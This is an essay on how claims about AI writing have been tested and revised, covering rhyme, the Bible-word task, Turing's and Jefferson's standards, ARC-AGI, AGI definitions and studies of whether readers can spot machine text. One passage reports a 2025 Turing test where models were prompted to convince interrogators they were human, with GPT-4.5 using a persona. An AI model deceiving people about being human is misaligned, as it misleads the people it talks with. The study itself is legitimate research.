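Early users complained that GPT-3's poems didn't rhyme. On 14 March 2023 a social-media user, prerationalist (2023), wrote that GPT-3 couldn't rhyme, and that GPT-3.5 usually could but was poor at metre and mixed up the ABAB and AABB patterns. GPT-4, the user said, could write the poem in the post. A reply pointed out that some of the poem's lines that should have rhymed still did not. The comparison is one person's impression, with no count of attempts.

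A common explanation for the early failures is that tokens carry no information about sound, so a model has to learn which words rhyme from how people use them. None of these comparisons isolates that cause, since GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in many ways. But later models also use tokens and can rhyme, so tokens may have made rhyme harder to learn but did not make it impossible.

By 2024 the complaint had reversed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) compared about 5,700 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 24 forms and styles and on some 40 subjects, with 3,700 poems from two large poetry collections. The models tended strongly to rhyme. That April, Davis reported that ChatGPT handled various verse forms impressively well but seemed completely unable to write blank verse, which has a regular metre and no rhyme. It also failed at two-beat lines of four syllables.

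A critic could have been right to say in 2020 that the best models couldn't rhyme, and right again to say in 2024 that they rhymed too much. The title of another paper, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, shows that by November 2024 Davis was also objecting to quality. Banality is much harder to retest than rhyme, because two readers can agree on every rhyme in a poem and still disagree about whether it is banal.

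### A sentence with no Biblical words

The case that has been followed most closely is also the most artificial. In 2024 Kirill Igumenshchev asked four leading models for a sentence without any words that appear in the Bible, and reported that all four failed. They were OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He saw the task as a reasoning test with a trick to it. It doesn't require memorising the Bible, because words for things invented since it was written almost certainly don't appear in it.

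In *LLM Challenge*, Gwern tried the task with a stricter prompt that ruled out words found in any translation of the Bible and asked for a reason for each word. With a little prompting, o1-pro and Claude models of the same period produced valid sentences such as "Pixelated videogames rasterized Pokemon software." They also failed in three recurring ways. Some answers were strings of nouns with no grammar, others included a word like "mining" on the grounds that its cryptocurrency sense is modern, and nearly all drew on the same few computer terms and brand names.

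Gwern has kept adding newer models. GPT-6 Astra wrote "Microbiologists centrifuge bacteriophages" and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote "Emacs autocompletes Haskell typeclasses", and he counts both as valid. A few models, including GPT-5 Pro, sometimes made up words instead. Those words aren't in the Bible, but they hardly make a sentence.

GPT-4.5, a very large model that doesn't reason at length by default, did the task much more easily than o3, a strong reasoning model. The more powerful o3-pro rarely broke the rule, but it was slow to come up with different kinds of words. Gwern concluded that the task depends more on recalling the right words than on reasoning, so Igumenshchev was probably wrong about what it measures. If that is right, better prompting and then larger models overturned the original claim. Better prompting produced valid sentences from models of the same generation, and larger models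 produced them more easily.

It is hard to say how much easier, because Gwern sorts examples by hand and doesn't report how many attempts each model needed. His sorting is also somewhat inconsistent. He lists "Telescopes photograph galaxies" as questionable but accepts "Telescopes photograph asteroids" and "Galaxies recycle hydrogen", which between them contain all three words. We can also learn little about literature from the task. Gwern doubts that any human or machine could write a meaningful story under a rule that forbids "the" and "because".

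### Bender and Koller on form and meaning

In 2020, the computational linguists Bender and Koller argued that training a model on form alone, that is, on words without the things they refer to, "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Bowman finds their proof convincing under one common definition of meaning, the relationship between language and something outside language. A system that encounters only text has no access to that relationship.

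He uses translation to show how little this implies about output. If a system built up a rich, structured picture of the world from text and used it to interpret every sentence it translated, it would still be translating without meaning under this definition. The quality of a translation is therefore not evidence for or against Bender and Koller's claim.

Like the miscounted trophies, the sample failures that accompany the argument can become obsolete when a later model answers well. The argument would then lose only an illustration.

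Some researchers have confused the two. Bowman describes a 2021 paper by Jang and Lukasiewicz that cites the proof as a reason for a new training technique, although models trained with it would still learn from form alone. If the proof is right, no such technique can overcome the limit it describes, and any improvement must come from fixing some other problem.

Bowman noted in 2021 that the argument justifies no strong prediction about models that learn from images as well as words. Many current models learn from both, so the argument does not cover them, but it is as strong as before for models trained only on text.

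Marcus rejected the idea that GPT-2 should be excused because it had seen only text. In his 2020 essay, he pointed out that readers understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" without any pictures. But those readers had already seen babies and shoes, so his example doesn't answer Bender and Koller's argument.

### Claims that erred the other way

Enthusiasts made mistakes too. In December 2019 The Economist published an interview with GPT-2 that read coherently. According to Marcus, the magazine left out four less coherent or less funny answers for every one it printed. The interview was therefore poor evidence of the answers a person talking to GPT-2 would get.

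Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led an AI group at Google, published some impressive conversations with the company's LaMDA model, but nobody outside Google could check them. The blogger who discussed Smith's theory suspected special training and heavy editing, and had twice asked Google for unedited output without getting a reply. Without that output, readers couldn't tell how often LaMDA did this well, though Google's silence doesn't show that the conversations were misleading.

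The best-known overclaim about text came in 2018, when Hassan and colleagues announced that machine translation had reached human parity, meaning that it was as good as human work. Bowman says that this severely overstated what they had achieved, though most of his paper is about the opposite error. He objects that their result fell short of what people would ordinarily expect of a human-level translator, and cites four papers against the announcement, two from 2018, one from 2019 and one from 2020.

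The standard was at fault in this case, whereas Marcus and Hofstadter were wrong about a cause. A later system might well match human translators by any reasonable test, but the 2018 announcement would still have been wrong when Hassan and colleagues made it. Critics published two rebuttals within the year, while no one reran all the failures that Marcus and Davis printed until 22 months later. Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion about how quickly such claims are corrected.

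The table sets out each claim with the latest evidence on it.

| Claim | Latest evidence | Was the proposed cause right? | Did the author revise the view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2020: GPT-2 has no idea what it is talking about | 2022: a newer GPT-3 got 5 to 7 of 9 failed prompts right | Wrong for these prompts; unsettled for reliability | He agreed that GPT-3 was better but kept his diagnosis |
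| Marcus and Davis, 2020: GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing more | 2022: 50% success on the full set, against 45% in 2020; 2023: GPT-4 solved 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed | It did not prevent success on these prompts; correct answers can't show whether the models lack a picture of the world | No; Marcus still thought a new approach was probably necessary |
| Hofstadter, 2022: GPT-3 has no idea that it has no idea | Another prompt let GPT-3 reject nonsense; later chatbots reportedly pass his examples | Partly wrong: the prompt was also to blame, and post-training probably removed that part | Gwern reports a change of mind about AI in 2023 |
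| Early users: GPT-3 cannot rhyme | 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 strongly prefer rhyme | Tokens may have made rhyme harder, but not impossible | The complaint changed to too much rhyme and banality |
| Igumenshchev, 2024: four leading models cannot write a sentence without Biblical words | 2026: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote valid ones | Probably wrong: knowledge matters more than reasoning | Gwern, not Igumenshchev, proposed the new cause |
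| Bender and Koller, 2020: form alone cannot teach meaning | No output can test the principle, though it can overturn their sample failures | Sound under one definition of meaning; no longer applies to models that also learn from images | Bowman reports no revision |
| Hassan and colleagues, 2018: machine translation has reached human parity | Four papers disputed it between 2018 and 2020 | They proposed no cause; the result did not justify the word "parity" | Bowman reports no retraction |

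## When changing the standard is fair and when it is moving the goalposts

Critics of machine verse first complained that it didn't rhyme, then that it rhymed too much, and by late 2024 that it was banal. Someone who likes the poems could accuse them of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success because a machine has met it or is about to, while keeping the old conclusion.

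To accuse a critic of moving the goalposts is to claim that the critic set a standard, replaced it because of the result, and still draws the same conclusion. Suppose a critic said in 2020 that machines couldn't write because their stories stopped being coherent after a page. If the stories are coherent by 2024, and the critic now says that machines can't write because their stories aren't funny, without explaining the switch, the critic has moved the goalposts. It would be fair to say instead, "Machines can now write coherent stories, and I want to know whether they can write funny ones."

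### Changes that only look like it

The fairer critic asks a new, harder question, as teachers often do. Once a student can write a coherent page, the teacher asks for a coherent chapter. Nobody objects, because the teacher no longer says that the student can't write a page.

Critics can also seem to change their objection when none of them has. Suppose that of 100 critics of machine fiction, 60 object to incoherence, 30 to cliché and 10 to the author's lack of life experience. When the stories become coherent, the 60 no longer object, and journalists who want a critical quote call one of the other 40. Readers then think the critics have changed their complaint.

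Promoters sometimes lower a standard. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a machine would play well enough to leave an average interrogator with at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. On BBC radio in 1952, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum, he thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". The two forecasts are compatible because five minutes with an average interrogator is a much easier test. Anyone who presents a pass on the five-minute test as a pass on the unrestricted one has lowered the standard.

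Proudfoot rejects the media's claim that Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, passed Turing's test. The disguise itself broke no rule, since Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) argues that a machine specially prepared for the game is not a valid player, and concludes that nobody has ever run a practical Turing test. This argument is hard to reconcile with Turing's 1950 paper, in which a machine "programmed for playing the game" makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid detection.

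### When a test measures the wrong thing

People may also have good reason to drop a test if they learn that it doesn't measure what they thought. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A bar exam has some construct validity for human candidates, because those who pass can usually do other things a lawyer needs to do, such as noticing that a client has left something out. A language model that passes may not be able to do those things. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) cites GPT-4's score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam as a milestone, but that score is weaker evidence of legal skill than the same score from a person.

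Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability, and that models with the ability pass a test for it 90% of the time. How much we can learn from a result then depends on how often models without the ability also pass.

| How often models without the ability pass | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |

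If researchers believed that 5% of models without an ability would pass a test for it and discover that 60% do, they are right to look for a better test. A pass should still make them slightly more confident that a model has the ability, raising the chance from 20% to 27%, and a failure remains strong evidence that it doesn't. A critic can therefore consistently discount passes on a test and still cite failures, but only if they have evidence that models without the ability often pass.

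Evidence that a test is flawed has to be something other than the fact that a machine passed it. If a critic argues that a machine passed, that machines can't think, and that the test therefore doesn't measure thinking, the critic has assumed the conclusion. Better evidence would be a model that passes but then fails when the tester rewords the questions or gives it other tasks that need the same ability.

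A crude method that passes a test would also discredit it. Some people reject Turing's test because a program could in theory pass it by searching a huge store of ready-made conversations. Turing and the mathematician Max Newman replied in the 1952 broadcast that such a search might take "thousands of millions of years". This imaginary program shows that passing doesn't logically prove thought, but it gives little reason to distrust a pass by a real machine.

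### Jefferson's sonnet

In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) set an early and demanding standard for machine writing. In the passage that Turing quotes, Jefferson said he would agree that "machine equals brain" only when a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", not by a "chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work.

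Jefferson's standard requires a certain kind of text, such as a sonnet, and requires that thoughts and feelings caused it. A reader can check a sonnet for rhyme, metre and sense, but the text can't prove that its author felt anything, since a person can write a love poem without being in love. If a machine wrote fifty good sonnets on request, we could rule out what Jefferson called the "chance fall of symbols", but the machine still might not feel anything.

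Turing replied by imagining an oral examination on the sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain answers like these "an easy contrivance".

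Turing argued that if such answers weren't enough, you could be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine. By the same reasoning, you could know that another person thinks only by being that person. He expected most people to accept his test rather than that conclusion.

Critics can reject Turing's test without doubting that other people think. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* objects that we accept other people as thinking beings on sight, without first judging their answers. We could defend that habit by pointing out that other people have bodies and brains like ours, a reason that doesn't depend on conversation and doesn't extend to a digital computer. *Can Machines Think*, an early reply to Turing in the journal Philosophy, similarly held that "I feel toothache" would not have the same significance coming from a machine, which might have a gramophone record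 inside. Turing's follow-up questions rule out a gramophone record, since a recording can't answer them, but they don't resolve another of the reply's examples, a parrot that could argue like a man and that we would still hesitate to credit with conscious thought.

The oral examination is therefore a better test of whether a machine understands a poem than the poem alone, but passing it doesn't meet Jefferson's demand for feeling. Jefferson was entitled to make that demand, and he stated both parts of his standard before anyone had built a machine that could attempt a sonnet, so someone who repeats the whole standard today isn't moving the goalposts. But his conclusion was about whether a machine equals a brain, and failing his standard doesn't mean that a machine's sonnets will be bad.

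According to Gonçalves, one of Turing's early opponents relied on a dictionary that contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". Under that definition a machine cannot think, whatever it does, so the opponent had no need to move the goalposts.

### "Various disabilities" and the AI effect

Turing also discussed critics who grant everything machines have done so far but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly and doing something really new. He thought these critics were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each good for only one narrow purpose. He argued that many of those limits came from how little the machines could store.

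Turing was kinder to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer Babbage never completed, could do only what we know how to order it to do. He agreed with the mathematician Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines of her time and was not denying that a later one might learn. On that reading, her remark was accurate about an early machine, and it was later critics who turned it into a claim about all machines.

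Turing also showed how a critic could retreat from one standard to another. A critic who says that a machine can never do anything new may fall back on saying that it can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He expected the critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. By then the objection is about consciousness, and no output can answer it. Turing thought that many objections of the form "a machine could never do X" were also about consciousness. He wrote that explaining how a machine might do X would not persuade such critics, because they would find any mechanical method "really rather base".

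People now use the name "AI effect" for the habit of no longer counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. In his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his own version to about 1970. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but he says he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The usual version is about the name of a field, while Tesler meant that people who take pride in human intelligence will reclassify anything a machine or an animal can do as something other than intelligence.

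The historian Pamela McCorduck called the version about the field an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think*. Other fields absorb AI's successes, which leaves AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The AI pioneer John McCarthy complained, according to Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025), that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." But a bank that stops calling its fraud-detection software "AI" hasn't necessarily changed its mind about anything. Tesler's own version is closer to moving the goalposts, but only if the same people first accept a sign of intelligence and then reject it when a machine shows it, and Tesler doesn't name anyone who did this.

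Chess shows why such cases are hard to judge. According to Scientific American, chess stood for thinking in general until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. This looks like the AI effect, but Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, which is independent evidence that a machine can play superbly without general intelligence. People who had believed otherwise were right to change the test, as long as they also admitted that a machine had done something they had thought required a mind.

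### Four questions to ask

These questions work best when put to a particular person about a particular change.

- Did the same person state the new standard beforehand? If so, the person hasn't moved anything. If not, the new standard may still be sincere. *Summits and Goalposts* (2026), an essay on this problem, describes a student with close friends she knew only online. She realised that she expected them to meet if one of them came to her area only when she compared them with AI companions, which can't. The essay compares AI to a contrast dye, which shows up what was already there. One way to check is to ask whether the person's past judgements of people fit the new standard.
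- Is there a reason for the change apart from the result? The essay borrows a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who trusted Newton proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Ptolemy's followers added circles to their model to fit each new observation, but the additions predicted nothing new. A good new standard should likewise tell us something we can check, such as which other tasks the machine will fail.
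- Did the person revise the earlier conclusion? Someone who said that no machine could write a coherent page, and has since read one, should say so before raising the next objection.
- Do humans pass the new standard? Proudfoot takes Turing's main message in 1952 to be that we shouldn't set the bar higher for computers than for people. In his 1950 paper, a contestant asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge declines, saying "I never could write poetry." Many people would have to give the same answer.

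Critics can also demand that a machine resemble people without checking what people are like. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, notes of a discussion in Manchester in October 1949, records Turing describing a machine that reaches a contradiction and goes back to look for its cause. Jefferson saw this as an argument against the machine and asked whether people do this. Turing answered that mathematicians do.

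### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern changed by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new pattern. Two more versions have followed.

| Version | What the new version emphasises | Best scores |
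|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Learning a rule from a few examples | About 5% in 2019; about 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2, early 2025 | Interpreting symbols and combining rules | Near human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Exploring, setting goals and planning in interactive puzzles | 0.5% at release; 62.7% in September 2026 |

Most of the history in the table comes from *Summits and Goalposts*, which defends the series as a fair sequence of tests. People can solve all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, and the essay gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. Its figures are already out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context.

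The series does well on most of the four questions. Chollet gave his definition before machines did well on the first test, and a new set of puzzles can measure the same ability. Each new version specifies abilities that the previous one tested less, and people pass it. Each also comes with a testable prediction that models which solve the old puzzles will struggle with the new ones. That prediction is less impressive than the one that led to the discovery of Neptune, because a designer who knows what current models get wrong can choose puzzles accordingly. How long scores stay low is more informative. Models took about five years to reach human level on the first version and about one year on the second, though some of that speed may come from developers training on similar puzzles.

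Whether anyone revised an earlier conclusion depends on what a high score was supposed to show. The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. That is consistent if each version of the test can show that a model lacks some ability but not that it has them all. But if passing is never enough, the foundation can keep publishing harder versions and never have to conclude that a model is AGI. The series would be fairer if the foundation announced in advance which results would change its answer.

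### A critic who changes objections

Suppose a literary critic called machine stories incoherent in 2020, clichéd in 2024 and empty of lived experience in 2026, and concluded each time that machines can't write literature.

The change from "incoherent" to "clichéd" may well be fair. A stale plot is hard to notice when it makes no sense, so the second fault may have become visible only after developers fixed the first. Editors also rejected clichéd stories by people long before 2020, so the standard isn't new. The critic should admit that coherence is no longer the problem and judge human writers just as strictly, since many of them also rely on clichés.

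The change to "no lived experience" is harder to defend. Every person has lived experience, including the author of a terrible story, so it can't be what separates good stories from bad ones. The critic could reply that lived experience is necessary but not sufficient. In that case it should make some difference on the page, perhaps in the details an author chooses, that the critic should be able to spot without knowing who wrote the story. If it makes no difference on the page, the critic is using the part of Jefferson's standard that no text can meet.

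A critic may have good reasons to care whether an author lived through what they describe. A reader who learns that a memoir of illness was invented can feel cheated, even though the text is the same. Expecting a memoir to come from real experience predates language models and applies to people as well. It would be strange to expect this of a novel about a Roman soldier, because no living author has had that experience. A critic who never raised the author's life when judging human novels, but raises it as soon as machine stories become coherent and fresh, is probably moving the goalposts.

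### Does a history of moved goalposts refute the next objection?

Enthusiasts often dismiss an objection to machine writing on the grounds that critics have always moved the goalposts. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Critics said that machines couldn't write well because their text lacked some quality.
2. Machines went on to produce text with that quality.
3. The same critics then demanded a different quality and kept their conclusion.
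4. They did this because machines had succeeded, and for no better reason.
5. Today's critics are raising their objection in the same way.
6. Therefore today's objection fails.

The first two premises are true of rhyme. The third is much harder to establish, because it requires statements from the same person before and after, and the complaints about rhyme came from several people. Even Gary Marcus, who kept his diagnosis after newer models solved many of the problems he had posed, is a doubtful example, because he had already complained in 2020 that such systems were unreliable and went on making the same complaint. The fourth premise is about motives, which outsiders mostly have to guess, and the fifth depends on today's critics resembling the old ones.

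Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A jealous reviewer can be right that a rival's novel is dull, and a critic who has changed standards for bad reasons can still be right about the latest standard. Whether a story is clichéd depends on the story, so finding out requires reading it.

A bad record justifies less trust in a critic's forecasts. Suppose a critic has predicted five times that no machine would do something within five years, and four of those predictions have failed. Someone who began with no view of the critic's accuracy should give the next prediction about a 29% chance of being right, using the standard estimate of (1 + 1)/(5 + 2). But that record covers only forecasts, and the same critic may have described each year's machine stories accurately, as Marcus did when he reported that GPT-2 miscounted trophies. In that case, we should trust the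 critic's descriptions of this year's stories more than the critic's predictions about next year's.

We also need to know how the forecasts in the record were chosen, because failed predictions are more memorable than ones that have held up. Turing's list of things people said a machine could never do is useful here because he wrote it before anyone could know how the items would turn out. Language models certainly make mistakes, which is on the list, and they use words properly by most ordinary standards, which is also on it. No text can show that a model enjoys strawberries and cream, another of the items. The same bias in what people remember affects the record of enthusiasts whose predictions came too early.

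### Whether machines have reached human-level intelligence

The same disagreement has been running on a larger scale since 2025. In Scientific American, the novelist and journalist Deni Ellis Béchard reported a friend's argument that AI had already achieved humanlike intelligence, and that most people in 1995 would agree if we could show them today's systems. Béchard wrote that they would have been astonished by, among other things, AI conversing fluently about science, translating speech instantly and drafting a serviceable will. He noted that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test that year to very little attention. He also cited Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the existing definition.

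Béchard nevertheless thought something was missing. He pointed to the complexity of having a human body, and to a 2025 Stanford report that found complex reasoning was still a challenge for AI. That report is now too old to describe the best systems. A better reply to his friend is that every fluent speaker people had met by 1995 was human, so they would have assumed that a fluent machine had all the other abilities humans have. They might have changed their minds after using one for a month.

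Both sides also use terms that have never had an agreed definition. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who argues that "AGI" was a useful term in 2006, when systems did single jobs such as filtering spam. She says today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If she is right, much of what looks like moving the goalposts comes from people who never shared a standard. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Someone who uses that definition can accept the Turing test result and still deny that OpenAI has built AGI, without changing any standard.

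Béchard writes, with some irony, that AGI came to mean solving doctoral mathematics, making fortunes on the stock market and writing prizewinning fiction. Almost nobody can do all three, so a system that can't do them may fall short of the best people in each field, but that doesn't show it is less intelligent than an ordinary person.

The dispute continued in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". That was true of its 99.9% score but not of the 62.7% score that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reported that Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. Neither score settles whether Astra is AGI under the charter's definition, which is about most economically valuable work rather than puzzles. Machines had probably met the looser standard of impressing a person from 1995 well before Astra, and anyone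 who used to hold that standard should say so.

Money also depends on what counts as AGI. Under an agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts must verify the declaration. Béchard asked how the panel would decide. The panel should publish its standard before OpenAI makes the declaration, because any later change would look like a favour to one of the companies.

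## Human-level as impossible to tell from human writing

"Human-level" is as loosely defined for a text as AGI is for a machine. One common definition is that readers cannot tell the text from human writing. To test this, researchers usually mix equal numbers of human and machine texts and ask readers which are which. Readers who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time, so the machine passes if their accuracy is close to 50%.

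Like any claim about a model, a claim that its writing passes as human depends on the judges, the length of the texts and how the text was elicited. It also depends on how good the human texts are and whether the readers know to look for machine-written text.

### Untrained readers and GPT-3

In one study, readers could not tell short texts by the original GPT-3 from human writing. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 online workers in the United States to rate five texts each on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes, all cut off soon after 100 words. Workers who saw a mix of GPT-2 and human texts identified 57.9% correctly, while those who saw a mix of GPT-3 and human texts identified 49.9%, about the same as guessing. For stories alone, accuracy fell from 62%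 with GPT-2 to 48% with GPT-3.

In a sample of 150 explanations, workers commented on form, such as spelling and tone, nearly twice as often as on content, even though GPT-3's fluency made form a poor guide. Some took spelling errors as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine. Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training, and the best, three practice rounds with explanations, raised accuracy only to 55%.

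The human stories were also a low standard for comparison. They were Reddit posts beginning "Once upon a time", and nobody had selected them for quality. Workers paid $1.25 for five texts could not tell about 100 words of GPT-3's fiction from this amateur fiction, but GPT-3 could pass that test without writing a good story.

### A Turing test with GPT-4.5

A suspicious reader can get more evidence from a conversation than from a fixed text, because the reader can ask questions. In the 2025 Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed, each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers ran the test on undergraduates and on people recruited online. The machines included recent language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that follows simple rules.

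Every language model had a basic prompt telling it to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 also had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Prompt | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 38% |
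| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

Adding the persona to the prompt doubled how often judges took GPT-4.5 for a human, without any change to the model, so someone who had tried only the basic prompt would have reported that GPT-4.5 fails the Turing test.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, but this doesn't mean they couldn't tell it from a human. If they had noticed no difference, they would have chosen it about half the time. They noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, and anyone who reversed their verdicts would have identified the machine in 73% of games. Neither passing for human nor being indistinguishable from one is much evidence of good prose here, since a persona that sends short, slangy messages has little occasion to write a good paragraph.

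### Short stories in "Bot or not"

In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) used published fiction as the human standard. They took three stories from a literary journal or a story collection and had ChatGPT generate three to match. In the first study, 1,682 adults each read one of the six and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. The researchers told some readers that a person had written the story and the others that ChatGPT had, sometimes falsely.

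Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher on both measures. They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. ChatGPT's stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants that found a similar penalty for writing labeled as AI-generated. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that nothing they tried reliably reduced it, including changing the story's perspective and presenting the work as a collaboration. A test that tells readers who wrote a text therefore measures their opinion of machines as well as of the text.

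In the second and third studies, 905 other readers each read one human story and one ChatGPT story on the same theme, then said which was which. TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania* reports 39.93% correct answers among 424 readers in the second study and 51.97% among 481 in the third, which took place months later.

Sears and Weisberg conclude that there is no general evidence that readers could tell the stories apart. Their conclusion fits the third study better than the second. If 424 people guessed at random, a score of 40% or lower would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Like the interrogators who chose GPT-4.5, these readers probably noticed a difference and misread it. The Indian Express reports that readers who relied on the language or on their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong. We would expect this if they liked ChatGPT's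 story better and assumed that a human had written the better story.

The study had many readers but only three pairs of stories, so one unusually clumsy human story or one unusually good machine story could change the results a lot. The stories also took only about five minutes to read.

The model was also old. The Indian Express calls it "ChatGPT 4.0", which presumably means GPT-4, released in March 2023, more than three years before the paper appeared in August 2026. Its success is weaker evidence about newer models than an old model's success usually is, because the success also depended on what readers knew when they took part, and readers have since seen much more machine text.

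### Readers who often write with language models

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who could tell model-written articles from human-written ones. The researchers collected 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications. For each one, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and a similar length.

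The researchers began with five freelancers and 60 articles. The four who did not use language models for writing labelled 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, and they were confident in their answers. The fifth edited machine text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well on the same articles without any training.

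These five experienced readers then judged four more sets, bringing the total to 300 articles. The new sets included text by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased text by GPT-4o and text by o1-pro, a reasoning model released during the research. For the last set, the researchers asked the readers what clues they used and instructed o1-pro to avoid them. The majority verdict was still right on all 60 articles in that set, and it was wrong on only one of the 300.

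Individual readers were less reliable. One caught at least 87% of the machine articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% of o1-pro's and none of those written to avoid the clues. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of human writing. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the set with Claude's text. The five readers' average accuracy was about 91%.

Voting accounts for the difference between 91% and near perfection. Suppose each of five readers is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

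p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

| Accuracy of each reader | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

This reasoning, applied to the five readers' actual error rates on each set, predicts one or two wrong verdicts in 300. They gave one, so their mistakes seem to have been fairly independent. It helped that they looked for different things. One noticed invented names, since 63% of GPT-4o's articles contained an Emily or a Sarah, and another checked whether quotations sounded natural. If all five had relied on the same clue, they would have been wrong about the same articles, and voting would not have reduced their errors.

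Majority voting doesn't help readers who are only guessing, and it hurts those who are wrong more often than right. Groups of five readers from the second study in "Bot or not" would probably have done worse than the readers did individually.

The two papers' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Russell and colleagues' four inexperienced readers were right about 52% of the time, much like the readers in Sears and Weisberg's third study. Sears and Weisberg also found that people more familiar with AI were better at telling the stories apart, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction were not.

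A group of readers can also average near 50% even if a few of them are very good at telling model text from human writing. The 95% confidence interval for the third study is about 47.5% to 56.4%. If one reader in eight had been right every time and the rest had guessed, the group would have scored about 56%, which is within that range.

How well experienced readers can spot AI-written fiction remains uncertain. Russell and colleagues used only journalism in their five main experiments and make no claim about other kinds of writing. Five readers are also too few to show how common this skill is.

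### Length, subject and suspicion

A longer text should be easier to identify, for the same reason that five readers do better than one. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* found that readers were right about 57% of texts on average, though individuals varied widely. If a reader with that accuracy judged 49 passages by one author, and the mistakes were independent, the majority verdict would be right about 84% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because an author who fools a reader on one page is likely to fool them on the next.

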